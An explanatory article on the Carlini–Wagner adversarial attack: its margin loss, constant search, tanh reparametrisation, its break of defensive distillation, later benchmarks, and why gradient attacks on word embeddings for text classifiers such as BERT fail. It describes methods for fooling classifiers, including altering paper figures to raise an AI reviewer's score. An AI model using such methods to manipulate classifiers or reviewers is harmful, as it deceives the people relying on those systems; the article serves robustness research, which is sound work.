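# The Carlini–Wagner attack on text: optimising adversarial sentences through continuous latent spaces

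## What is an adversarial example, and how do neural networks represent text?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while a person would still judge it as before. Much of the research concerns image recognition, where a neural network processes a picture as a grid of numbers and an attacker can shift each number by a tiny amount. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes one of the best-known methods for finding such shifts. Later researchers tried to apply it to text, where the input is a string of words and a word cannot be shifted by a tiny amount.

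In a famous example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" and moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The new picture looked the same to a human, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon".

*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) gives a comparable example using a customer review. The reviewer praised the food and coffee and added that the place was busy and not very big, and a sentiment classifier rated the review positive. The attack added one sentence at the start: "It's quite busy and thieves very big but people don't normally stay accusing." The classifier then rated the review negative. The added sentence copies the reviewer's last one, with "thieves" in place of "not" and "accusing" in place of "long". A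 reader would notice the odd wording but would presumably still see that the customer was satisfied.

For the panda image, calculus almost immediately gives the direction in which to change each pixel, but no such direction leads from the word "not" to the word "thieves". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes images as a continuous domain to which gradient methods apply directly, and names the discreteness of text as one of the main challenges for attacks on language. Wang and colleagues still used gradients, but they had to apply them through an intermediate space of vectors.

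### From an input to a label, and back again

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Given an input x, a neural classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, which Carlini and Wagner write as Z(x). A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, which is also the one with the highest logit. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three does not change them. An attacker therefore needs to raise one logit above the rest.

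To train such a network, its developers choose a loss, a number that is large when the network's answers are bad. They then compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker uses the same calculus but holds the weights fixed and changes the input. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, also computes how the output responds to a change in the input, as Xu, Ma and colleagues point out in their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

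The panda needed a single step of this kind. If J is the loss for the correct label, the altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and ε is the size of the shift. Every pixel moves by ε, in whichever direction makes the correct label less likely.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small shift can matter using a linear model, in which a score is a weighted sum of the n input numbers. Shifting each number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. No number changes by more than ε, but the total effect on the score grows with n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If m were 0.01, a shift of 0.007 would raise the score by about 10.5, and a lead of ten logits corresponds to odds of roughly 22,000 to one. Random noise of the same size changes the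 score very little because its effects cancel out.

Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same trick to work. On images of handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A thirteen-word sentence, by contrast, gives an attacker only thirteen places to change, and each change is a discrete jump from one word to another.

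The idea is older than deep learning. NIST traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", showed that deep image classifiers have the same weakness, and Battista Biggio and colleagues independently arrived at a similar gradient-based method. Szegedy's group looked for the image x′ closest to x that the network would assign to a chosen class t. That problem is hard to solve as it stands, so they minimised a sum instead:

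c · ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′)

The first term keeps the new image close to the original, the second is small when the network gives class t a high score, and the constant c sets the balance between them. They solved the problem repeatedly with different values of c to find the closest image that the network classified as t. Carlini and Wagner kept the sum of a distance and a penalty but looked for a better penalty.

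### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong output, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong output. The panda attack was untargeted. It pushed the image away from "panda", and the classifier happened to label it "gibbon". The distinction disappears when a classifier has only two classes, but the classifiers that Wang and colleagues attacked predict one to five stars, and the attack had to turn a favourable review into a one-star review specifically. Targeted attacks are harder, and a successful one is better evidence of how much control an attacker has.

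In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and so compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot, and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST's reason for studying white-box attacks is that they test a system against the worst-case adversary, even though such access may sound unrealistic for a commercial system. An attacker without access to the weights can also build adversarial examples on their own model and try them on the target, a method called transfer. This works surprisingly often. Goodfellow and colleagues built examples on a digit classifier that they had trained to resist their attack, and an ordinary classifier got 40.9% of them wrong, compared with 89.4% of those built on the ordinary classifier itself.

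The attacker also needs a limit on how much may change, because otherwise they could simply replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon. For images, the limit is usually on the distance between the original and the altered version, and three measures of distance are common. For example, an image might have three pixels with brightness values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). Alteration A changes only the middle pixel, to 0.8. Alteration B changes every pixel by 0.1, giving (0.3, 0.4, 0.8).

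| Distance | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many pixels changed | 1 | 3 |
| L2 | straight-line distance: the root of the summed squares | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| L∞ | the largest change to any one pixel | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Alteration A is smaller by L0, and B is smaller by L2 and L∞. All three measures approximate what a person would notice, but Carlini and Wagner concede that none does so perfectly.

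For prose they are much worse. Deleting "not" from a sentence is a change of one word, and it reverses the meaning. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, drew the conclusion that an attacker should leave the original text alone and add a new sentence to it. They tested systems that answer questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia, and required that the added sentence look relevant without contradicting the right answer. Across sixteen systems the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one, fell from 75% to 36%. This is the appended-sentence attack. Wang and colleagues adopted it, which is why their review gained a sentence and lost nothing. (They put the new sentence at the front of reviews and at the end of question-answering passages. The name covers both.)

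### Words as vectors, sentences as vectors

Before a network can process text, the text must be converted into numbers. A program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. BERT, one of the networks that Wang and colleagues attacked, has a vocabulary of roughly 30,000 tokens. Each token's number is only its position in the list, so token 2,000 is no closer in meaning to token 2,001 than to token 29,000.

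The network therefore begins by replacing each token with a vector, called its word embedding, which it looks up in a table with one row per token. In the version of BERT that Wang and colleagues used, each vector has 768 numbers. Training sets the values in the table along with the network's other weights. Everything after the lookup is smooth arithmetic ending in logits, just as it is for an image.

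Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to get similar vectors, even when their meanings differ. Jia and Liang used GloVe, a published set of word vectors, in a 100-dimensional version learned from Wikipedia. To change a question's meaning while keeping its form, they replaced names with near neighbours in the vector space, so "ABC" became "NBC". These two vectors are close because both names belong to American television networks, but a sentence that is true of one network may well be false of the other.

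An attacker with white-box access can use gradients to work out how to shift the 768 numbers in the word embedding for "not". But the shifted vector will almost never be a row of the embedding table, and no text can produce a vector that isn't in the table.

An autoencoder provides a different set of vectors. It has an encoder, which turns an input into a vector z, and a decoder, which turns z back into the input. The space of possible z vectors is called the latent space. Developers train the two networks together until the output matches the input. For text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives to the original words, so it reaches zero only if the decoder gives every one of them a probability of 1. This setup is useful to an attacker because the decoder will still output tokens if z is moved by any amount in any direction, though not every kind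 of autoencoder has a latent space suited to an attack.

Word embeddings and latent sentence vectors are easy to confuse because both are lists of a few hundred numbers. A word embedding represents one token and is the same row of the embedding table in every sentence, while a latent sentence vector is computed from the whole sentence. The embedding table is part of the model under attack, but the attacker supplies the autoencoder that produces the latent vectors. Only about 30,000 points in the word embedding space correspond to anything a person could type, whereas every point in the latent space decodes to some string of words, though it may be a poor one.

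The two also differ in what a small shift can do. The sentence-level version of Wang and colleagues' attack alters a single vector for the whole sentence. It turned "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989" into "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", changing every word except the name, which the attack held fixed. The word-level version adjusts a separate vector for each word, and it turned "I had an emergency situation" into "I had an appalled situation". Even these vectors are not word embeddings in the sense above, because the encoder produces them and the decoder turns them back into text.

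### What a successful attack proves

Researchers build attacks partly to measure robustness. Xu and colleagues define a classifier's robustness at a given input as the size of the smallest change that makes it misclassify that input. This number is usually too hard to compute exactly, but an attack gives an upper bound, because if it finds a change of size 0.5 that works, the robustness cannot be more than 0.5. A lower bound requires a proof that no smaller change would work, an approach Carlini and Wagner describe as sound but substantially harder in practice.

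A failed attack gives no bound on a network's robustness. Defensive distillation, which hardens a network by training it on the softened probabilities of an earlier one, had cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded against it on 100% of images, finding adversarial examples that the older attacks had missed.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Random testing helps little. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. They recommend designing attacks for the particular defence, which is still good advice. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*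 (2024), a standard set of attacks succeeded on at most 52% of images, while an attack adapted to the defence succeeded on more than 85%. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack itself by running it on a version of the defence modified to guarantee that an adversarial example exists. If the attack doesn't find that example, its failure against the original defence is not evidence of robustness.

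The European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that certificates based on flawed attack tools may be invalid. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that even robustness to small changes in images remains largely unsolved, and that gradient-based attacks are less effective on discrete text. So when an attack on a text classifier fails, a weak search may well be a likelier explanation than a strong classifier.

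An attack on text succeeds only if people still read the altered text correctly, so this needs checking. Jia and Liang gave their altered paragraphs to crowdworkers, whose F1 score fell from 92.6 to 79.5. The drop partly reflects the method, which picked the worst of up to five versions of each question and so gave ordinary human mistakes several chances to count. When they instead added one sentence chosen at random from those that people had approved, the human score was 89.2.

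## How do Carlini and Wagner turn misclassification into an optimisation problem?

Suppose an attacker has an image x and wants a classifier to assign it to a chosen wrong class t. Carlini and Wagner write the task as a search for the smallest change δ that achieves this:

minimise D(x, x + δ)
subject to C(x + δ) = t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

D is one of the three distances (L0, L2 or L∞), and C(x) is the class that the network picks. The condition C(x + δ) = t makes the problem hard to optimise. As the image shifts, the predicted class stays "panda" until it jumps to "gibbon". Between jumps the class is constant, so an optimiser has no gradient to follow.

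They replace the condition with a function f that is zero or less when the network picks t and above zero when it picks anything else. Unlike the answer itself, f can change gradually, so it does have a gradient. They then add f to the distance, weighted by a constant c:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

For some positive value of c, the best solution to this problem is also the best solution to the original one. The sum has the same form as the one Szegedy's group used. But many functions fit the definition of f, and Carlini and Wagner's main contribution was to compare them.

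### Seven candidate penalties

They tried seven functions on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The table gives the results for 1,000 random cases with a randomly chosen target class.

| | What the function is based on | Success | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | cross-entropy, the usual training loss | 100% | 4.35 |
| f₂ | highest other probability minus the target's, never below 0 | 44% | 3.22 |
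| f₃ | a smoothed version of f₂ | 44% | 3.47 |
| f₄ | the target probability's shortfall from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| f₅ | the logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| f₆ | highest other logit minus the target's, never below 0 | 100% | 3.47 |
| f₇ | a smoothed version of f₆ | 100% | 3.53 |

The mean distances cover only successful attacks, which flatters f₂, f₃ and f₄, since they presumably failed on the harder cases. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer of all. Their own figures are kinder to it: it always succeeded, with changes about a quarter larger than those of f₆, while the three functions built on raw probabilities failed about half the time. (The distances here are about twice those in the final evaluation below. The paper doesn't say why, but the two sets would roughly agree if these were squared distances.)

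They chose f₆ and added one parameter, κ (kappa). The result is the margin loss:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Suppose a classifier gives three classes logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, and the attacker wants the class with 1.0. Then f is the highest other logit minus the target's, which is 3.0. The class with 2.5 affects f only if its logit becomes the highest other logit. If the attack raises the target's logit to 4.2 while the former leader stays at 4.0, the difference is −0.2. When κ is 0, f cannot go below 0, so only the distance term still acts, and it moves the image back towards the original. If κ is 1 instead, f is −0.2 and can still fall, so the attack keeps increasing the target's lead until it reaches 1. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they want the smallest change and raise it when they want an example that the network misclassifies with confidence.

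The margin works better than a probability because its slope is steadier between the original image and the adversarial one. The target's logit rises almost linearly along that path, with a correlation above 0.9 over the first 1,000 test images of each of two datasets. Softmax turns this line into an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at first and then steep. With two classes and a target 12 logits behind, the target's probability is about 0.000006, and a small rise in its logit increases that probability by only 0.000006 times the rise. Once the two classes are level, the factor is 0.25, some 40,000 times greater.

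The same constant c multiplies f throughout the search. If c is large enough to get the search moving, it is far too large later, when the distance term has almost no effect and the search moves straight towards the target class. With a c small enough for the later steps, the search never leaves the original image. For f₄, the average c found was about a million. For the cross-entropy penalty, Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The logit margin keeps roughly the same slope throughout, so one value of c can work for the whole search. The good result for f₅ fits this explanation, because its logarithm largely cancels the exponential in softmax.

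### Choosing c and keeping the pixels valid

A toy problem with one variable shows what c does. Suppose the margin starts at 3 and falls by 2 for every unit of δ, so the attack needs δ = 1.5, and the attacker minimises δ² + c·f with κ = 0. Until the attack succeeds, increasing δ raises the distance term at a rate of 2δ and lowers the penalty term at a rate of 2c. The search settles where these rates balance, at δ = c, so the attack fails with c = 1 and just succeeds with c = 1.5. A larger c doesn't change the solution, because f stays at 0 once δ reaches 1.5. With hundreds of pixels, though, a large c makes the first steps of gradient descent follow f alone, and the search can end up at an adversarial example that is further away than necessary.

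In the MNIST experiments, too, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. In 70% of cases this gave a distance within 5% of the best that any c could achieve, and in 98% of cases within 30%. The search takes a lot of computation. When comparing penalties, they ran 20 rounds of it, each with 10,000 steps of gradient descent, for a total of 200,000 steps per image and target.

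The pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. One remedy is to clip any stray pixel after each step, but many optimisers carry over momentum from earlier steps, and the clipping upsets it. Another is to clip only the copy of the image that goes into f. A pixel that has drifted well past 1 then has a gradient of zero and may never come back. Carlini and Wagner prefer to change the variable. For each pixel they optimise an unrestricted number w and compute the pixel from it:

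x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, a w of 2 gives 0.98, and a w of −2 gives 0.02. The complete L2 attack is then to find the w that minimises

‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

For the margin loss, the choice of remedy made only a modest difference. The mean distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside f. Using tanh lets the attacker choose any optimiser, even one that cannot keep a variable within limits. Carlini and Wagner mostly used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions, but more slowly.

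Gradient descent can still get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. To reduce that risk, Carlini and Wagner run the search from several random starting points close to the original image, each no farther from it than the best adversarial example found so far.

### Changing few pixels, or every pixel slightly

L0 distance, the number of pixels changed, is the closest analogue of changing only a few words in a sentence. It has no useful gradient either, because a pixel counts as one change whether it moves by 0.001 or by 0.9. Carlini and Wagner get around this by elimination:

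1. Run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of f at that pixel. This estimates how much the pixel's change helped to lower f.
3. Return the pixel that helped least to its original value and bar the attack from changing it again.
4. Run the L2 attack on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution, and repeat until it fails.

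The pixels that could still change in the last successful attack form a small set, though not necessarily the smallest possible. Ranking pixels only by the size of their change gave sets 1.5 times as large, because a pixel can change a lot without much effect on the classifier's output.

On MNIST the attack changed an average of 16 pixels out of 784. The best earlier method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which instead starts with no pixels and adds them in pairs, needed 45. JSMA could not run on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because there are too many pairs of pixels. The new attack changed an average of 410 pixels there, less than half a percent of the image. The changes to the MNIST digits were visible, however, because an attack limited to a few pixels has to change each one a lot.

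L∞ measures the largest change to any one pixel, so its gradient acts only on the pixel that has changed most. Gradient descent reduces that change, another pixel's change becomes the largest, and the search alternates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change that exceeds a threshold τ. They start with τ at 1 and reduce it by 10% each time all the changes fall below it.

### Rounding to whole pixel values

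An image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the optimiser treats it as a real number. Carlini and Wagner ignore the difference during the search and round at the end. Rounding shifts a value by at most half a step, or about 0.002 on the scale from 0 to 1. Earlier attackers could mostly ignore this error because they changed pixels by as much as 0.1.

The new attack made changes small enough for rounding to affect the result. Its average L2 distance on ImageNet was 0.96. If an attacker spread that evenly over the 268,203 numbers in each image, each number would move by less than half a step, and rounding would undo the whole attack. The actual changes are uneven, so many survive, but rounding can still return an image to its original class.

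If rounding the pixel values to whole numbers breaks the attack, Carlini and Wagner repair the image with a greedy search, changing one pixel value at a time to another whole number until the attack works again. The search never failed in their experiments, and the success rates they report are for the rounded images. The repair is easy because the nearest valid value is never more than half a step from the one the optimiser chose.

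### How small the changes were

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. Besides MNIST and ImageNet, they used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their networks classified 99.5% of the MNIST digits and 80% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and for ImageNet they used Inception v3, a published network. They ran each attack with a random target class, with the easiest target for that image, and with the hardest. The L2 attack succeeded every time, with these average distances:

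| Dataset | Random target | Hardest target | Easiest target | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.32 | 0.91 |

A distance of 1.76 on MNIST, spread evenly across the image, would change each pixel by 16 steps out of 255. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.33 would change each colour value by about one and a half steps. Carlini and Wagner judged almost all the altered digits and all the altered CIFAR-10 photographs to be indistinguishable from the originals, though they did not test this on other viewers.

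DeepFool, then one of the strongest L2 attacks, treats the network as if it were linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary, and repeats. It cannot aim for a chosen class, so the fair comparison is with the new attack aimed at the easiest class. In that comparison, the new attack found changes that ranged from about a third smaller than DeepFool's on MNIST to five times smaller on CIFAR-10.

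The L∞ attack had less of an advantage. With random targets on CIFAR-10, its average largest change was 0.013, against 0.014 for an older method that repeats the panda attack in small steps. With the easiest targets, the older method did slightly better, at 0.0078 against 0.0092, although the abstract claims that the new attacks are "never worse". The L2 and L∞ attacks were also typically 10 to 100 times slower than their predecessors, although none took more than a few minutes per image.

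### Defensive distillation

The attack became well known for breaking a defence that had looked very strong. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed training two networks in turn, using a softmax with a "temperature" T that divides every logit before the exponential. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains the first network at a high temperature, say 100, and records its probabilities for every training image. An image of a 7 might come out as 80% "seven" and 20% "one". The defender then trains a second network of the same shape on these probabilities as labels, at the same temperature, and uses it at temperature 1.

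Papernot and colleagues found that distillation reduced the gradients that attackers rely on by a factor of 10³⁰, which they thought explained the defence's success. Carlini and Wagner traced it to limited numerical precision. During training, softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger to give confident answers. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature is set back to 1, the logits are no longer divided, so what would have been a lead of 10 is now 1,000, and the probability of the losing class is around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. An attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities then has no direction to follow. But dividing all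 the logits by 100 would not change any of the network's decisions, so the larger logits don't make adversarial examples any rarer.

The margin loss avoids the problem because it uses the logits rather than the softmax outputs. Using logits is not enough by itself. One version of JSMA also uses them, but it failed on distilled networks because it gives a change in a very unlikely class the same weight as a change in the leading one. The margin loss depends only on the logits of the target class and the highest-scoring other class.

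The L2 attack always succeeded against distilled networks, but it needed somewhat larger changes. With random targets, the average distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost nothing. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, though the changes were still tiny. The temperature experiment is stronger evidence against distillation. In the original work on distillation, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 cut an attack's success rate on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%. With the new attack, Carlini and Wagner found no relation between the temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example (a correlation of −0.05).

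The diagnosis alone was enough for much of this break. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) had already fooled a distilled network on 96.4% of MNIST images by shrinking the inputs to softmax in a standard attack and making two other small changes. The single-step attack from the panda example still failed after the same correction, and they could not explain why.

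They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by transferring adversarial examples from another network. Transfer depends on κ, because an example that barely crosses one network's boundary may well fall short of another's. Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary networks on separate halves of MNIST and attacked the first. As they raised κ from 0 to 20, the share of examples that also fooled the second network climbed steadily to nearly 100%. When the second network was distilled, κ had to reach 40. They recommend this transfer test for any defence, including those that block gradients completely. A year later, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a modified version.

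### The attack in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the L2 attack, often as a second check alongside a faster method. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses it with a newer set of attacks to test a variant of the attention mechanism. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) uses it, with κ set to 0, to alter the figures in a scientific paper so that an AI reviewer gives the paper a higher score. That attack succeeds if the overall score rises by a set amount, such as one point, so its objective differs somewhat from classification.

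AutoAttack has replaced the Carlini–Wagner attack as the standard test for defences on images. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack as a set of four attacks that need no tuning, and proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence. Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent, which fixes a maximum distance and looks for the worst image within it. The third looks for the smallest change, as Carlini and Wagner do, and the fourth is a black-box attack. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack almost always found lower robustness than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the difference was over ten percentage points.

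Croce and Hein also found that the margin loss changes with the scale of the logits, so a network with extreme logits could in principle still disrupt an attack that uses it. To remove this dependence, they divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the earlier example, the leading class is 1.5 ahead of the second and 3.0 ahead of the third, which gives a ratio of 0.5. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the margin grows to 150 but the ratio stays at 0.5. With the same search method, attacks on 43 defended models left an average accuracy of 54.0% using cross-entropy, 49.5% using Carlini and Wagner's margin and 48.5% using the ratio. Most of the improvement over cross-entropy came from the margin itself, though on individual models the margin did up to 21% worse than the ratio.

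A direct comparison of attacks is less favourable to the complete method. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and scored how close each came to the best result any of them achieved, with 100 as the maximum. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the best implementation of the L2 attack scored 96.0, while the top attacks scored 98.9. Against a network with a certified defence, it scored 60.3, while the best attack scored 88.7. The L2 attack was not in the top five on average, and the L∞ version was among the five worst on CIFAR-10. Scores also depended on the code, as another library's version of the same L2 attack scored only 65.3 against the undefended network.

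These scores were measured with a limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. Carlini and Wagner's 200,000 steps would take about 400,000 passes, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten both the gradient descent and the search for c. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the attack is inefficient, but weaker evidence about what it can find without that limit. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary by the same group, names four newer methods as consistently the best, including DDN, which also looks for the smallest L2 change.

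Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticise AutoAttack for measuring robustness at one fixed distance. They show that rankings of defences change with that distance. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences they tested moved by at least five places. Like Carlini and Wagner, they look for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image, but they use combinations of seven newer attacks, which do not include Carlini and Wagner's own. Their L2 combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences that they had not used to choose the combinations.

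The margin loss has lasted better than the search procedure around it. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describe the elastic-net attack as a generalisation of the L2 attack. It keeps the loss and changes only the distance and the optimiser. Wang and colleagues also keep the loss in T3, where the attacker changes a latent vector instead of pixels.

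## Why does the attack break down when applied directly to words?

Carlini and Wagner's attack adds a distance to a margin loss, minimises the sum by gradient descent, and rounds every pixel to a whole number. To run it on a sentence, an attacker could replace the pixels with word embeddings and change nothing else. The margin loss would still work, because a text classifier also produces logits, but the distance, the gradient descent and the rounding would cause problems.

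### No small changes and no gradient

On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner could give a photograph any label they chose by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which nobody could see. The smallest change an attacker can make to a sentence's wording is to swap, add or delete one word, and a reader sees the new word as clearly as the old one. This undermines the distance term, because a small enough distance no longer makes the change invisible, as it does in an image. The attacker can only hope that the reader takes the changed sentence to mean the same thing.

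Gradient descent also fails. It uses the change in the loss when the input moves slightly, but the model receives each word as a row number in an embedding table, and there is no row 2,000.1. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that the loss therefore has no gradient with respect to the words. Without a gradient, the attacker has to try substitutions. For a 30-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 900,000 ways to replace one word and about 390 billion ways to replace two.

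A gradient does exist one step later, at the embeddings, because everything after the lookup is smooth. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used it against a classifier of film reviews that represented each word by 128 numbers. They used the gradient to work out whether each number should go up or down. They could not change the numbers freely, because the result had to be the vector of one of the 10,000 words in the classifier's dictionary. Instead, they replaced a word with the dictionary word whose vector differed from it in the directions closest to those they wanted, and repeated this with other words until the label changed.

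This worked on all 2,000 reviews in the training set, with an average of 9 swaps in 71 words. But the procedure doesn't keep the new word close to the old one, so it effectively drops the distance term. The attack changed the opening of one negative review from "I wouldn't rent this one" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". Papernot and colleagues left the grammar of the altered reviews to future work.

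### The nearest word can be far away

An attacker who wants to keep the distance term can treat embeddings like pixels. Gradient descent moves the vectors freely, and the attacker then replaces each one with the nearest vector that belongs to a real word, a step called projection. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018) proposed this approach in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, using DeepFool and another gradient attack designed for images. On film reviews and newswire stories, they reported high-quality adversarial texts that differed from the originals by only a few words. They withdrew the preprint two days after posting it because it lacked "some crucial details", so their results deserve little weight.

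Suppose, as a toy example, that each embedding has two numbers, with "good" at (1, 0) and "fine" at (0.8, 0.6). The classifier gives a word at (a, b) the score 3a − b − 2.1 and labels it positive if the score is above zero. The attack starts from "good", moves in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and stops at (0.7, 0.1).

| | Position | Score | Distance from the optimised point |
|---|---|---|---|
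| "good" | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Optimised point | (0.7, 0.1) | −0.1 | 0 |
| "fine" | (0.8, 0.6) | −0.3 | 0.51 |

The optimised point fools the classifier, but its nearest word is "good", so projection undoes the attack. The word "fine" would have worked, but the search missed it because the only real word it scored was the one it started from.

Rounding a pixel moves it by about 0.002 at most, so Carlini and Wagner could always correct for it. In the toy example, the attack moves the vector by 0.32, and projection moves it back by the same amount.

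Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and words are spread very thinly through them. A grid with two points along each of 300 axes would have about 10⁹⁰ points, while a vocabulary of 30,000 words could fill such a grid in only about 15 dimensions. An optimised vector is therefore likely to end up far from any word.

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) tested optimising first and rounding afterwards on a model that condenses a news sentence into a short summary. The attack had to make chosen words appear in the summary, and it failed on all 100 sentences they tried from Gigaword, a collection of news text.

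That result doesn't strictly contradict Gong and colleagues, who had an easier goal. Their classifiers chose between a handful of labels, and a small perturbation may be enough to change one label into another. To make a summariser produce a chosen word, an attack has to make that word score higher than every other word in the vocabulary. But *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (2018) reports a similar problem to *Seq2Sick*, describing attacks that use gradients at the embedding layer as efficient but with a poor success rate.

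### A small change to every word

The L2 distance causes a separate problem because it leads gradient descent to spread the change across many words. Suppose ten words in a sentence are equally useful to the attacker, and the attack needs shifts that add up to 1. Moving one word by 1 gives a squared distance of 1² = 1. Moving all ten by 0.1 gives a squared distance of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the penalty is ten times smaller.

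Spreading many tiny changes across the input works well for an image, where they are harder to see than one large change, but very badly for a sentence. If all the shifts are small, every vector projects back to its original word and the sentence stays the same. If they are large enough to reach other words, most of the sentence may change at once. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) criticises Gong and colleagues' method on these grounds, saying that it replaces all the words with their neighbours and produces "word-salad outputs".

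Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack would also produce vectors that lie between words, although it looks more suitable because it limits how many pixels change. An attacker could adapt it to text by restoring the least useful words after each round until only a few could still change, but each round would still be an L2 attack, which doesn't keep vectors on real words. With fewer words to change, each vector would also have to move further, as the pixels do in the L0 attack.

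### Close vectors, different sentences

Even if the projection works and the attack changes only a few words, each to a close neighbour, the new sentence can still be bad, because the distance compares words one position at a time. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, "A child is splashing in the water" became "A children is unionists in the water". The vectors for "child" and "children" are presumably close, but "a children is" is ungrammatical, and a sum of distances between single words has no term for combinations. Alzantot and colleagues reject the workaround for this reason, writing that swapping words for their neighbours without regard to syntax will certainly produce sentences that look odd.

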